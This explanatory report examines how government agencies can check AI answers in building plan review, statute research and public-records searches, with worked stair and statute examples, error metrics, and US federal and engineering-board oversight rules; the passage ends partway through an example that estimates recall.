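# Human verification of AI plan reviews, statute checks and document searches in government

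## Three government checking tasks and how an AI answer can be wrong

In plan review, city staff check construction drawings and calculations against building, zoning and fire codes before they issue a permit. Agency lawyers read statutes to determine what the law requires or allows. Records officers search government files for documents that members of the public have requested. These jobs are slow, require trained people and consist mostly of reading, so public agencies have begun to give parts of them to artificial intelligence (AI). The tools are mainly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions about a document. For plan review, vendors often combine them with software that extracts lines and measurements from drawings.

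CivCheck, an American vendor of plan-checking software, was working with more than 20 cities in August 2026, some of them only in trials, according to Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026). In Canada, the City of Kingston's *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes* describes a tool that building staff use to check each new application for code compliance, zoning compliance and missing documents. Almost a fifth of US federal agencies reported using AI or machine learning to process records requests, according to the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS, 2025). The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) counts a record 1.7 million federal requests in fiscal year 2025.

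In all three tasks, a person or program follows roughly the same steps of reading the source, selecting the relevant rule, applying it and reporting the result. An error can occur at any step, and a small example from each task shows how.

### A stair and a building code

Morrison, an official of the City of East Wenatchee in Washington State, asked an online building-code forum which minimum stair width applied to a five-storey hotel. The hotel had sprinklers throughout and 82 people on each floor. Two interior stairs served each floor, so 41 people would use each one. The designer had drawn the stairs 48 inches wide, but some sprinkler and standpipe pipes stuck out into that width. Morrison had found three possible minimums in the code: 48, 44 and 36 inches.

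Software can read the printed "48" on the stair drawing correctly and still get the width wrong, because the width that matters is the space the pipes leave free. The pipes can take up four inches if the minimum is 44 inches, or twelve if it is 36. They may also appear on a different sheet from the stair, or only in a later version of the plans, in which case a program could read every word of the earlier version and still miss them. Arizona State University's *Building Permit Review*, an account of work on swimming-pool plans with the City of Scottsdale, describes submissions in which the original plan was missing, contractors numbered their revisions in incompatible ways, and fence details appeared only in later revisions.

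The next step is to choose the rule, starting with the edition of the code. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.27.095 Building permit application*, a city judges a complete application by the building ordinance in effect when the applicant filed it. New versions of the state's stairway rule, the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-50-1011*, took effect in July 2016, July 2020 and March 2024. So a complete application from February 2024 falls under the 2020 version even if the reviewer first opens it in May. Old editions also stay online, where a search can find them. In the City of Seattle's *2018 Seattle Building Code* (2018), the ceiling-height rule cites section 1207.2, which became section 1208.2 in the next edition.

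Within the right edition, the relevant text is short. Section 1011.2 of the City of Seattle's *2021 Seattle Building Code* (2021) sets a minimum stair width of 44 inches. It also does three other things that a hasty reader, human or otherwise, could skip:

- It lowers the minimum to 36 inches for stairs "serving an occupant load of less than 50".
- It points to section 1009.3 for stairs that form part of an accessible escape route, which is where Morrison's 48 inches comes from. In Morrison's account that section has an exception of its own for buildings with sprinklers throughout.
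- It refers to section 1005.1 for required capacity, which depends on how many people use the stair.

The International Code Council's *2025 Oregon Fire Code* (2025) contains the capacity calculation. Its chapter on escape routes duplicates the International Building Code, the model text that American cities and states adopt and amend. The reviewer multiplies the number of people by 0.3 inches to get the required stair width. For 41 people that gives 12.3 inches, which is below the fixed minimum, so the minimum applies. For 160 people it gives 48 inches, and a tool that checked only the 44-inch minimum would pass a stair that is four inches too narrow. In most kinds of building, having both sprinklers and a voice alarm system lowers the factor to 0.2 inches, so the same 160 people need only 32 inches and the 44-inch minimum applies again.

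The number of people is also calculated from a rule. The Oregon text allows one person per 200 square feet of residential floor and one per 150 square feet of business floor. At the residential rate, 82 people correspond to about 16,400 square feet. If software misclassified that floor as offices, it would calculate about 109 people from the same drawing, or nearly 55 per stair, and the 36-inch exception would no longer apply.

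On Morrison's figures, the 48-inch rule doesn't apply because there are sprinklers, and the 44-inch rule doesn't apply because few people use each stair, which leaves 36 inches. That depends on counting only the 41 people assigned to each stair. Someone who reads "serving" to mean the whole floor would count 82 and require 44 inches. Any error here would be in applying a rule that everyone has found and read.

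Cilurso (2025) writes in *AI and Its Impact on the Building Industry* that exceptions, repeated terminology and references between sections make building codes "tricky" for language models. Cilurso manages digital products at the International Code Council, which publishes the model codes and sells an AI tool for searching them. The stair example has all of these features. Seattle's code contains a second rule, in section 1009.7.4, that requires 48 inches between handrails and also has an exception for sprinklers. But that rule concerns stairs from outdoor areas where people wait for rescue, so a tool that cited it for an ordinary hotel stair would be citing a real section that doesn't apply.

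### A statute and a deduction

Suppose a state once paid someone too much in food stamps. The person later loses a job and claims unemployment benefit. Can the state take the old debt out of the new benefit? Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, used this question, asking whether a state's statutes authorise the deduction. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first looks up passages and then writes an answer from them.)

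For West Virginia the answer is yes. The West Virginia Legislature's *§21A-6-17. Food stamp overissuance intercept of unemployment benefits* requires the commissioner in charge of unemployment benefits to "deduct and withhold" food-stamp overissuance debts. But a program might first retrieve the West Virginia Legislature's *§21A-10-2. Assignment of benefits invalid; exemption from process; exception*, which protects unemployment benefits from debt collection except for child support, certain federal tax levies, and debts for necessaries during unemployment. Food-stamp debts are not among the exceptions, so anyone who read only this section would wrongly answer no, and would have a genuine citation and an accurate quotation to support it. The deduction section overrides this protection because its opening states that it applies "notwithstanding" the protective section, but the protective section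 does not refer to it.

Later subsections also put conditions on the "yes". They define the debts by reference to federal law, and the whole section applies only if another department has arranged to reimburse the commissioner's administrative costs. A bare "yes" would be enough for someone compiling a table, but it might mislead an official who was about to withhold money.

The right section can be hard to find. Alabama's authority for the deduction is in a chapter titled "Directory of New Hires", according to Justia's *2023 Code of Alabama* (2023). A search limited to the unemployment chapter would miss it and could turn up a similar section instead. That section, in Justia's *2006 Alabama Code* (2006), also requires an official to deduct and withhold money from unemployment compensation, but for child support. Afane and colleagues describe a similar problem in Michigan, where a section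 on the food-stamp program lets the state share information with the US Department of Agriculture but doesn't authorize any deduction.

Errors can also arise in applying the text. The Arizona Legislature's *23-789.01. Recovery of uncollected overissuance of food stamp coupons; definitions* provides that the department "may" deduct, while West Virginia's commissioner "shall". The answer for both states is yes if the question is whether the agency has authority to deduct, but only West Virginia's is yes if the question is whether it must. Afane and colleagues point out that legislatures also leave expired rules in their codes. Michigan still prints a benefit formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and Indiana prints one for claims from before July 2012. Whether such a rule counts as the state's law depends on what the person asking meant, and a question that leaves this open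 will get answers that differ for no good reason.

When a language model writes the report, which is the last step, it can cite a law or case that does not exist. Afane and colleagues count more than four hundred court cases worldwide in which filings involved citations or statutes that AI tools had made up. The tools were mostly consumer chatbots rather than the specialised products of legal publishers.

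Lawyers often need the answer for all fifty states. They use a statutory survey, which lists every legal provision that answers a given question, in one body of law or across several. Each failure above can then occur for any of the fifty states. If the survey lists only the states that authorise the deduction, a reader can't tell whether a state left off the list has no such law or the tool overlooked it.

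### A request for emails about a contract

In an invented example, someone asks a US federal agency for all emails about its contract with a paving company. The Freedom of Information Act, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, defines a search as a review of agency records, "manually or by automated means", to locate those that are responsive to the request, meaning that they fall within it. The definition neither permits nor prohibits the use of AI.

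This task has an extra step at the beginning, because somebody has to decide where to look. A recent case shows what can go wrong there, though it had nothing to do with AI. Darek Kitlinski asked a Justice Department office for one employee's electronic messages containing the name "Kitlinski". Two keyword searches of the office's Microsoft 365 system returned nothing. Kitlinski argued that the system can also keep "journaled" copies of emails, which survive even if the user deletes the original, and that the office had never confirmed searching them. In *Kitlinski v. Department of Justice* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed. If those copies existed for the relevant period, the office had to search them, and it was no defence that the requester had not mentioned them earlier. The court ordered the office either to verify that its searches had included the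 journaled emails or to search again. (The published text of the order once prints the keyword as "Kitlinksi", with two letters swapped. There is no sign that the office made the same slip, but anyone who typed that into a search box would also get nothing.)

Next, the software has to be able to read the files it has reached. Microsoft calls an item "partially indexed" if its search system could not process all of it. The usual cause in email is an attachment that the system cannot open. Other causes include encryption with another company's product, a password, excessive size and an unsupported file type. In the paving request, the signed contract might be a password-protected attachment. A search for its contents would then miss it, however well the AI read the other files.

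Then somebody has to decide what "about the contract" means. A search for the contract number misses every email that calls it "the Elm Street job", while a search for "paving" returns a discussion of someone's driveway. A language model can handle both cases because it processes meaning as well as exact words, but it still needs enough context. A message that consists of "Fine, go ahead" may be the agency's approval of a price increase, and no reader could know that without the message it answers.

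The report to the requester is then a bundle of documents, or a letter that there are none.

### Errors that leave a trace and errors that do not

Some of these failures produce something a person can check. If a tool reports that a stair is 43 inches wide where section 1011.2 requires 44, a reviewer can measure the stair on the drawing and read the section. Anyone who looks up an invented statute will find that it doesn't exist, and anyone who reads an email about a driveway can easily tell what it is about. People know where to look, though checking takes time and they may not bother.

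An omission gives the reviewer no such starting point. The missed violation has no entry in the report, the overlooked Alabama section has no citation, and the unread attachment is absent from the bundle. To discover an omission, a reviewer has to go back to the drawings, the code or the mailbox and redo at least part of the original job. Afane and colleagues encountered this problem with their own errors. When a tool wrongly reported that a state had a law, it gave its reasoning and a source to check, but it had retrieved nothing when it missed a law.

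The same kind of mistake can cause either a false flag, meaning a reported problem that does not exist, or an omission. If software misreads a 44-inch stair as 34 inches, it raises a false flag, and the applicant has good reason to complain. If it misreads a 34-inch stair as 44 inches, it misses a violation that the applicant has no reason to complain about and will probably never know about. Requesters would object to missing emails, but they cannot see which ones are missing. An agency will therefore tend to learn about its false flags from ordinary complaints, but very little about its omissions.

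Good design can make some omissions visible. A plan-review tool can list every requirement it examined and the measurement it used, so that someone checking the list can catch a wrong "pass". A search system can list the files it failed to read, as Microsoft's category of partially indexed items in effect makes possible. Neither list will reveal a requirement that the tool failed to identify as applicable, or a mailbox that nobody thought to search.

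### Recall, precision, accuracy and coverage

People who buy and test these systems use a few measures to describe the systems' errors, but the terms are confusing. Grossman and Cormack (2013), in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*, complained that in the software-assisted review of legal documents, people used different terms for the same thing and the same terms for different things. For example, "false positive" usually means a problem reported in error, but an office that treats "pass" as the positive result will use it for a violation the system missed. The terms "false flag" and "missed violation" avoid this ambiguity.

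In a hypothetical example, a tool runs 1,000 checks on a set of plans, and 50 of those checks involve a real violation. The tool finds 30 of the violations and raises 20 false flags.

| | Real violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports a problem | 30 | 20 (false flags) | 50 |
| Tool reports no problem | 20 (missed violations) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the number of items the tool correctly found divided by the number it should have found. Here that is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of reported items that were correct. The tool reported 50 problems and 30 were real, so precision is also 60%. The two are equal only because the number of missed violations equals the number of false flags. A tool that flagged all 1,000 checks would have 100% recall and 5% precision.

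Accuracy is the share of all checks that came out right, counting both correct reports and correct passes. Here it is 30 plus 930 out of 1,000, or 96%. That is little better than a tool that passed everything, which would be right 950 times and score 95%. Nuix's *Glossary*, written for users of a document-review product, also warns that accuracy can be high even when the software has found few of the documents that matter. Accuracy can also rank two tools in the wrong order. A tool that found only 25 of the violations but raised just five false flags would score 97%, so an agency that chose by accuracy would prefer it even though it missed five more violations.

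Coverage is the share of applicable requirements or records that the system examined. Suppose 1,200 requirements applied to these plans and the tool checked 1,000 of them, for a coverage of 83%. If there are ten more violations among the other 200, the tool has found 30 out of 60, and its recall over the whole job is 50%. The 60% figure is accurate only for the requirements the tool checked.

In this example, omissions also take more work to measure than false alarms. A reviewer can work out precision by checking the 50 problems that the tool reported, but working out recall requires knowing that there were 50 real violations, 20 of which are scattered among the 950 passes, about one in every 48. Recall can be no more trustworthy than the people or methods that produced the answer key, which is the set of answers that a tester treats as correct.

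### Four views of how to check

Views differ on how an agency should check AI answers. One view is that a qualified official must check every result. Another is that agencies should test their AI systems on samples and rely on the measured error rates. A third is that software can decide clear-cut cases without prior human review. The fourth is that human review often fails as a safeguard, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

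People who hold these views disagree about some questions that evidence can at least partly settle. They differ on how often the software finds the same problems as a human plan reviewer, and whether human answers are good enough to serve as the answer key for statute checks. They also differ on how an agency can learn what a document search has missed, and whether checking costs less than the AI saves.

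## The view that a qualified official must check every result

According to the Florida League of Cities' *Buyer's Guide* (2026), every AI permitting tool it covers flags possible problems and points to the rule, "but a person still makes the decision". The League's *City Spotlights*, a shorter guide from the same year, advises cities to begin with pre-screening, an automated check of an application before staff review it, and to leave approvals and interpretations to staff. Lisa Capener-Hunt, the chief building official of Kingston, Ontario, calls the city's new tool "in no way a replacement for staff expertise", according to the City of Kingston.

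Some people think a human decision at the end is not enough, and that a qualified person should compare each AI result with the drawing, the statute or the mailbox before the agency acts on it. Their argument is based on who has the legal power to decide, how much judgement the work takes, what harm a mistake can cause, and who answers for it afterwards.

### The case for checking each result

Thomas explains to building officials in Washington State, in *Legal Aspects of Code Administration*, that many American cities have only the powers that a charter or state law gives them. The model building code gives one officer, the building official, the power to suspend or revoke a permit. An applicant who disagrees with that officer can appeal to a board, and sometimes then to a court. At the hearing, the official has to explain why the department refused the application. An official who knew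 only that the software had flagged something would find that hard.

Codes also leave room for judgement. Applicants can propose alternative methods and materials, and Seattle's staff sometimes waive the requirement for a survey. In the hotel stair example, the required width depended on how an official read the word "serving". Supporters want a person with authority to settle such questions. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement.

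The argument from safety is older than AI. Thomas teaches that a plan reviewer's error may endanger the people in the building, and illustrates the stakes with disasters such as the Kansas City Hyatt, where 114 people died and two engineers lost their licences. Thomas also teaches that someone should double-check the reviewer's work and that an architect's or engineer's stamp is not always enough. This advice is about human reviewers, so people who want AI results checked are asking for a precaution that the trade already recommends for its own staff.

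The check also has to come early, because a permit is hard to take back. According to Thomas, the city in *Snyder v. Minneapolis* issued a permit to demolish a building and put up a new one. After the owner had demolished the old building, the city discovered its mistake and revoked the permit for the new one. The court found for the owner. Thomas adds that courts would often rather leave the code unenforced than revoke a permit.

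Thomas tells officials that courts in Washington State accept revocations but hold the person who made the mistake financially responsible. But the model code protects officials from the costs of lawsuits over acts in the lawful discharge of their duties, and Thomas calls it very rare for a building department to be held liable. Even so, an appeals board or a court can still question a named person. Engineering bodies also hold their members responsible. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for American engineering firms, states that the licensed engineer remains responsible however the firm uses AI.

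These arguments don't all support the same rule. The legal argument establishes who must decide, but an official who approves a stack of AI reports without opening them has still formally decided. The accountability argument has the same limit, since people can be responsible for things they never looked at. Only the arguments from safety and judgement give a reason to examine each result. Written rules vary considerably in how much they require beyond a signature.

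### What federal policy requires

The main US federal policy is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies, so it can apply to a federal lawyer's statute search or a federal records officer's email search, but not to a city's permit office.

OMB's strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists some uses that it presumes are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of fire and life safety systems in buildings. The list does not name plan review, legal research or records searches, so an agency has to apply the general definition to them.

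For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment
- write an impact assessment and have someone outside the development team review it
- monitor performance, with periodic human review where feasible
- train the people who operate the system
- offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate
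- ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases"

The last item comes closest to a duty to check, but OMB doesn't define "suitable", so an agency could satisfy it without anyone examining each output. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, where prior approval would be impracticable. An agency's chief AI officer can also exempt pilots of limited scale and duration by certifying them, and can waive individual requirements in writing.

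Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies about their compliance for the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some had complied, others had reclassified their uses, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. Records officers also do this as part of their job.

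*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) gives a much more exact account of human review. It explains how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, interprets M-25-21. The AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. When software compares résumés with a job's minimum qualifications, it must identify the documents behind each result, and the official must be able to open them and use them to justify the decision. If the software recommends candidates or proposes rejecting them, the official's own conclusion must also go in the file. If the official's recorded reasons merely restate the AI's, the agency should treat the use as high-impact, whatever its procedures call the review step.

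Kupor's memorandum covers only hiring, and M-25-21 prevails where the two conflict. The memorandum is still a useful standard for the other tasks because it distinguishes reviewing a result from ratifying it and describes the evidence that would show which one an official had done.

It also gives agencies an odd incentive, because an agency whose officials review carefully can classify the tool as not high-impact and no longer has to follow M-25-21's rules on testing and monitoring. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, points out that agencies have often reasoned this way about tools that don't make the decision themselves. Such a tool can still have a large effect on the outcome.

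In a document search, the software chooses which emails a records officer sees, so the officer's review is not fully independent, even if the officer reads every email returned and justifies each release from the email itself. For résumé screening, Kupor partly addresses this problem by asking agencies to establish accuracy through sampling, with particular attention to results that would remove an applicant from consideration. Even this demanding version of individual review therefore relies on testing the system as a whole.

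A newer memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers agencies' purchases of language models. Agencies had until March 2026 to give staff a way to report outputs that violate those principles, but staff can report only the problems they notice.

### What city policies require

City announcements tend to promise that staff will make the final decision, but that promise can describe very different amounts of work.

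In Toronto, applicants for small residential projects can run an AI check before they file. City staff then review the application in full, whether or not the applicant used the tool, according to the City of Toronto (2026). If the software misses a violation, the official review is supposed to catch it, as it would have before, though the applicant may lose some time. Because staff still do the full review, any saving has to come from better applications.

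In Kingston, staff run the software only at intake, and qualified staff check every application before final approval. Hernando County in Florida has gone further. According to the League, its tool sends applications in which it finds no problems to staff for final approval. "Final approval" could mean a second full review or a quick look at a clean report, and only the full review would be likely to catch a violation the tool missed.

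The League advises buyers to confirm that their own staff will make the final decision and that each finding names a code section and a plan sheet. The advice has no legal force, but it is practical. A reviewer can check a finding with those references in a few minutes, but has to search the whole set of plans if the finding says only "possible exit problem."

### What engineering rules require

Engineers have stricter rules because their signatures have legal force. An American engineer puts a seal on final drawings before giving them to a client or a public agency. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes model rules for the states. Under one of these rules, quoted by the Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024), the seal certifies that the engineer did the work or had "responsible charge" of it.

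The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines "responsible charge" narrowly. The engineer has to take part from conception to completion, so someone who only reviews the drawings afterwards has not been in responsible charge. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the definition to "Engineer A", who used AI for two jobs. One was a report on a groundwater contaminant, for which Engineer A checked key facts against journal articles and revised the wording. The society's ethics board accepted that review as adequate, but objected that Engineer A had put a client's private data into the tool without permission and had left out technical citations.

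Engineer A gave the design drawings only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and noticed that key safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board called this use of AI unethical and wrote that AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work". The missing safety features are the more worrying error, because nothing on the drawings shows that they are missing.

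State boards differ in how much they spell out:

- The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors sets out the most concrete duties, in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Engineers must be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI program. They may give it only data that they have verified as accurate and complete, and they should keep records of inputs, methods and validation.
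- The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes on an NCEES position statement from 2025. It calls for independent checks before anyone uses an AI result, and for clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The board notes that Idaho has not adopted the statement into law or rule.
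- The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided that its existing rules already covered AI adequately and issued no new opinion.

Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) treats sign-off as a personal responsibility that an engineer cannot delegate to a tool. The federation of national associations recommends matching the amount of checking to the risk. Tidying up a text needs only a basic review. Work that affects regulatory compliance or formal sign-off needs formal verification, a clear trail back to the source data, and an independent review.

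These rules mainly govern people who produce engineering work, while a city's plan reviewer checks someone else's and need not be a licensed engineer. The State of Texas' *Texas Administrative Code* extends the duty to seal to licensed public employees, but only for their own engineering work. NSPE's definition of responsible charge can't fully apply to plan reviewers either, because it excludes reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, which is a plan reviewer's job. North Carolina's test does apply well to plan review, where it would mean that anyone who signs off on an AI finding about a stair should be able to work out the required width without the AI.

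### How to check one answer

Taken together, these duties imply a check with five steps. For a plan-review finding, the reviewer would:

1. Open the cited section in the edition that applied when the applicant filed, including local amendments. The League warns that someone has to update the tool whenever codes change, and advises cities to ask whether that is the vendor's job or theirs.
2. Find the sheet in the latest version of the plans and measure again, including anything that sticks out into the space.
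3. Read the definitions, the exceptions and the sections that the cited rule refers to.
4. Put the report aside and look for what is absent from it. The reviewer lists the requirements that apply to this kind of building and finds the ones the report never mentions. There is a good argument for writing the list before reading the report, since ten flags draw attention to ten places.
5. Record the reason for accepting or overriding the finding, with the section, sheet and measurement. Thomas recommends notes and a standard review form even when no AI is involved.

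To check a cited statute, the reader opens the section on the legislature's own site and confirms that it is still in force and concerns the right program. Alabama's child-support deduction, for example, closely resembles a food-stamp deduction. The reader then checks the definitions and conditions, such as West Virginia's requirement that another department has arranged to reimburse the costs.

To find provisions the AI missed, the reader has to search the entire code for the subject and then for the number of the cited section. The second search is needed because a later provision may override that section. For example, a reader who had found only the section that protects unemployment benefits would find West Virginia's deduction law this way. If the AI answered "no" and cited nothing, the reader has no section to open, and these searches are the whole check. The reader should record in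 the file which searches they ran and why the answer follows from the text.

In a records search, the officer reads each returned document with its attachments and the messages it replies to, and compares it with the dates, people and subject in the request. To look for missing documents, the officer lists the mailboxes and systems that could hold such records and compares that list with what the software searched. The officer also opens files that the software could not read and tries other words for the subject, such as "the Elm Street job" for a paving contract. A log of these steps would show a court which systems the office had covered, which is the point on which the Justice Department office lost in the Kitlinski case.

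The agency may also have to keep the AI's output. In Florida, the League warns, prompts, outputs and vendor logs can all be public records. Federal agencies have a little more latitude. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that the National Archives has no single rule for every case. The official's own reasons belong in the file whether or not the agency keeps the output, because without them nobody can later tell whether the official reviewed the result or simply approved it.

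### A stair, checked in full

A hypothetical apartment building in Seattle has sprinklers throughout, two stairs and a second floor of offices. The AI report has one entry about Stair 2. It lists the stair's width on the third floor as 42 inches, citing sheet A-103, and the width required by section 1011.2 as 44 inches.

The reviewer confirms from the filing date that Seattle's 2021 code applies and opens the section, which does set a minimum of 44 inches. The latest version of sheet A-103 shows 42 inches between the walls, as reported. But a standpipe takes up three of those inches, leaving 39, so the problem so far looks worse than the software reported.

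An exception lowers the minimum to 36 inches if the stair serves fewer than 50 people. The third floor has 18,000 square feet of apartments. At the model code's rate of one person per 200 square feet, that is 90 people, or 45 for each stair. The capacity rule requires 0.3 inches per person, or 13.5 inches, so the 36-inch minimum governs. The 48-inch rule for accessible escape routes doesn't apply because the building has sprinklers throughout. The stair is three inches wider than required, so the entry is a false positive.

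The reviewer has now dealt with everything the report contained about this stair. The fourth step is to look at what the report left out, which is the other floors. The second floor is the same size, but offices count one person per 150 square feet. That makes 120 people, or 60 for each stair, so the exception for fewer than 50 no longer applies, and the flight down from the second floor has to be 44 inches wide. It has the same standpipe and the same 39 inches of free width, so it is five inches too narrow.

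The reviewer might write: "Third-floor flag overridden. 45 people per stair, 36-inch exception in 1011.2 applies, 39 inches clear on A-103. New correction: flight from second floor, A-102. 60 people per stair, 44 inches required, 39 clear." Another official could check every part of that note without asking the reviewer.

### The limit that supporters concede

The reviewer carried out the first three steps perfectly, but all three began from the flag. They allowed the reviewer to remove a false flag but not to find the missed violation, because no entry in the report led to the second floor. Reviewers cannot find what the software left out by following its citations.

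People who favour human review acknowledge that omissions happen. Engineers Europe warns that AI output can look plausible while leaving things out. The League tells its members that Seattle learned from its trial that pre-screening saves the applicant a full review cycle only if the software catches every correction a staff reviewer would have made.

The fourth step, finding omissions, takes by far the most work. On a large set of plans, listing every applicable requirement and looking for each one nearly repeats the original review. Toronto still does this work because it has kept its complete staff review, but an agency that bought the software because it was short of reviewers may be unable to. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has already reached that conclusion about the department's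 own staffing. If officials do only the first three steps on every result, the agency can truthfully report that a qualified person checked everything the software found, even though nobody has looked for what it missed.

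## The view that agencies should test AI systems on samples

Suppose a city's permit software produces 10,000 results a month, and the city can spare 100 hours of expert time to check them. Checking every result would leave the experts 36 seconds for each. If they instead check 300 chosen at random, they have 20 minutes for each, which is long enough to go back to the drawings and look for what the software left out. The other 9,700 results go unchecked that month, but the city can estimate how often its software is wrong, including how often it omits something.

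Some people who study government think testing AI systems on samples is the better use of the time. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for it in *Evaluation as Due Process*. All four have worked at RegLab, a Stanford University research group. They write about unemployment and food benefits, where short-staffed American states are trying out AI.

### The legal argument for measuring errors

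The argument starts from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about the procedures that government owes people before it takes a benefit away. Courts weigh the person's interest, the government's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, and how much a further safeguard would help. Ho and colleagues point out that an agency can't weigh a risk it has never measured. They also think individual appeals probably do little to improve the accuracy of the whole system. They concede that no American law explicitly requires evaluation, so they are proposing a way to read existing law.

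Supporters of this view apply the same standard to offices without AI. Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants of fraud, with an error rate of 93%. Missouri processed food benefits manually, but it had so few staff that applicants could hardly get the required interview, and it then denied them for not having had one. Both states ended up in court over due process. Supporters therefore argue that an agency should measure how often its staff are wrong before it decides whether software is worse.

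A report on AI in regulatory enforcement by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2024) also calls for robust auditing and evaluation of the systems that agencies have piloted. Martin, Surani and colleagues disagree more directly with people who want a human check on everything. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, they call it a mistake to attach the same safeguards, such as a right to human review, to every use of AI, and want the process to match the level of risk.

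The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has done this kind of testing for decades. It began answering taxpayers' questions by telephone in 1974. In 1978 a congressional committee asked government auditors whether the answers were right, and about 87% of a small sample were. The IRS objected to how the auditors designed later tests, so it began making its own test calls in 1988. It now records calls and reviews a random sample, and it reported that about 90% of answers were accurate in 2023.

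The IRS also tried software that guided its telephone staff through the questions to ask. Early results showed a 21% improvement in accuracy, but the auditors found that the IRS hadn't considered whether staff used the software properly, "or at all". OMB refused further funding until the IRS had done more testing. The same objection would apply to a city that tests its plan-review software without the reviewers who use it.

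Few agencies have followed the IRS. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses that affect people's rights, but none appears in its evaluation plan for 2025, according to *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026).

### Choosing the error and drawing the sample

The agency first has to decide which errors to count. For plan review, it might count each violation that the software missed and that would have led a reviewer to ask for a correction. A wrong page number in a correct finding would then not count.

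Offices tend to measure whatever is easiest. The Social Security Administration's performance plan sets a target of 215 days for processing disability claims and promotes automation as a way to meet it. Ho and colleagues note in *The Law of Evaluation* that the plan contains little about how to measure the accuracy of the automated steps. They also describe how federal agencies required to set their own performance goals learned to choose goals they could reliably meet. So it makes sense to write down the definition of the measure and its pass mark before anyone has seen a result.

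Next, someone draws the sample at random from everything the software produced, including the results marked "no problem", because missed violations can only be among those. For the same reason, document reviewers sample the files that a search rejected. Reviewers shouldn't pick the cases themselves, because they will pick the ones that look odd. Agencies also shouldn't rely on complaints from applicants, which will mostly turn up false flags.

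A sample of 300 results from three large buildings is much weaker evidence than 300 results from 300 buildings, because one misread drawing can cause dozens of related errors. A sample of results also can't include requirements that the software never examined, so the experts have to review some projects from scratch as well.

### Two experts who have not seen the AI's answer

Two qualified people then answer each sampled question separately, without seeing the software's answer. This is the step an agency in a hurry is most likely to drop, since it is quicker to show an expert the AI's answer and ask whether it looks right.

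Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label quotations from community conversations by theme, some unaided and others with labels suggested by a language model. The people with suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall pattern of labels. The model scored higher when the researchers graded it against those labels. The task was subjective and the labellers were online workers, so the effect on a building official measuring a stair may well be smaller. Even so, an agency has no reason to take the risk, because it can hide the AI's answer from the official.

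When the two experts disagree, they discuss the case or a third person decides, ideally without knowing which answer matches the software's. Some disagreements will be about what the rule means, such as how to read "serving" in the stair exception. The office should settle those questions in its own policy and report such cases separately.

The experts answer on their own before anyone compares their answers with the AI's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, used this order. Its annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgements, and an expert later reviewed the cases where they differed. In several of those cases, the model had correctly found something the annotators had missed. Comparing the answers at this stage can fill some gaps in the human answer key without letting the AI influence the first answers.

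Testing on samples takes a lot of time. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a field experiment at a public body in which two in-house experts scored each response. The scoring took each expert several hours.

### Reporting recall, precision and the uncertainty

The agency should report recall and precision rather than accuracy. Afane and colleagues tested two commercial tools on questions about state unemployment law, using an answer key by federal attorneys that itself had gaps. Lexis+ AI answered 64% of the questions correctly and Westlaw AI 58%. But Lexis+ AI had a recall of 29%, so it missed about seven in ten of the laws it should have found, while Westlaw AI had a recall of 91% but raised many false flags. A buyer worried about omissions who compared only accuracy would have chosen the tool that missed more laws.

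Estimated recall also needs an interval, because it depends on a small number of misses. Suppose a tool has run 100,000 checks and reported 5,000 problems. Staff review all 5,000 as part of their normal work and find that 3,000 are real, so precision is 60%. Experts then examine a random 300 of the 95,000 passes and find six missed violations, or 2%. At that rate, all the passes would contain about 1,900 missed violations, so estimated recall is 3,000 out of 4,900, or 61%.

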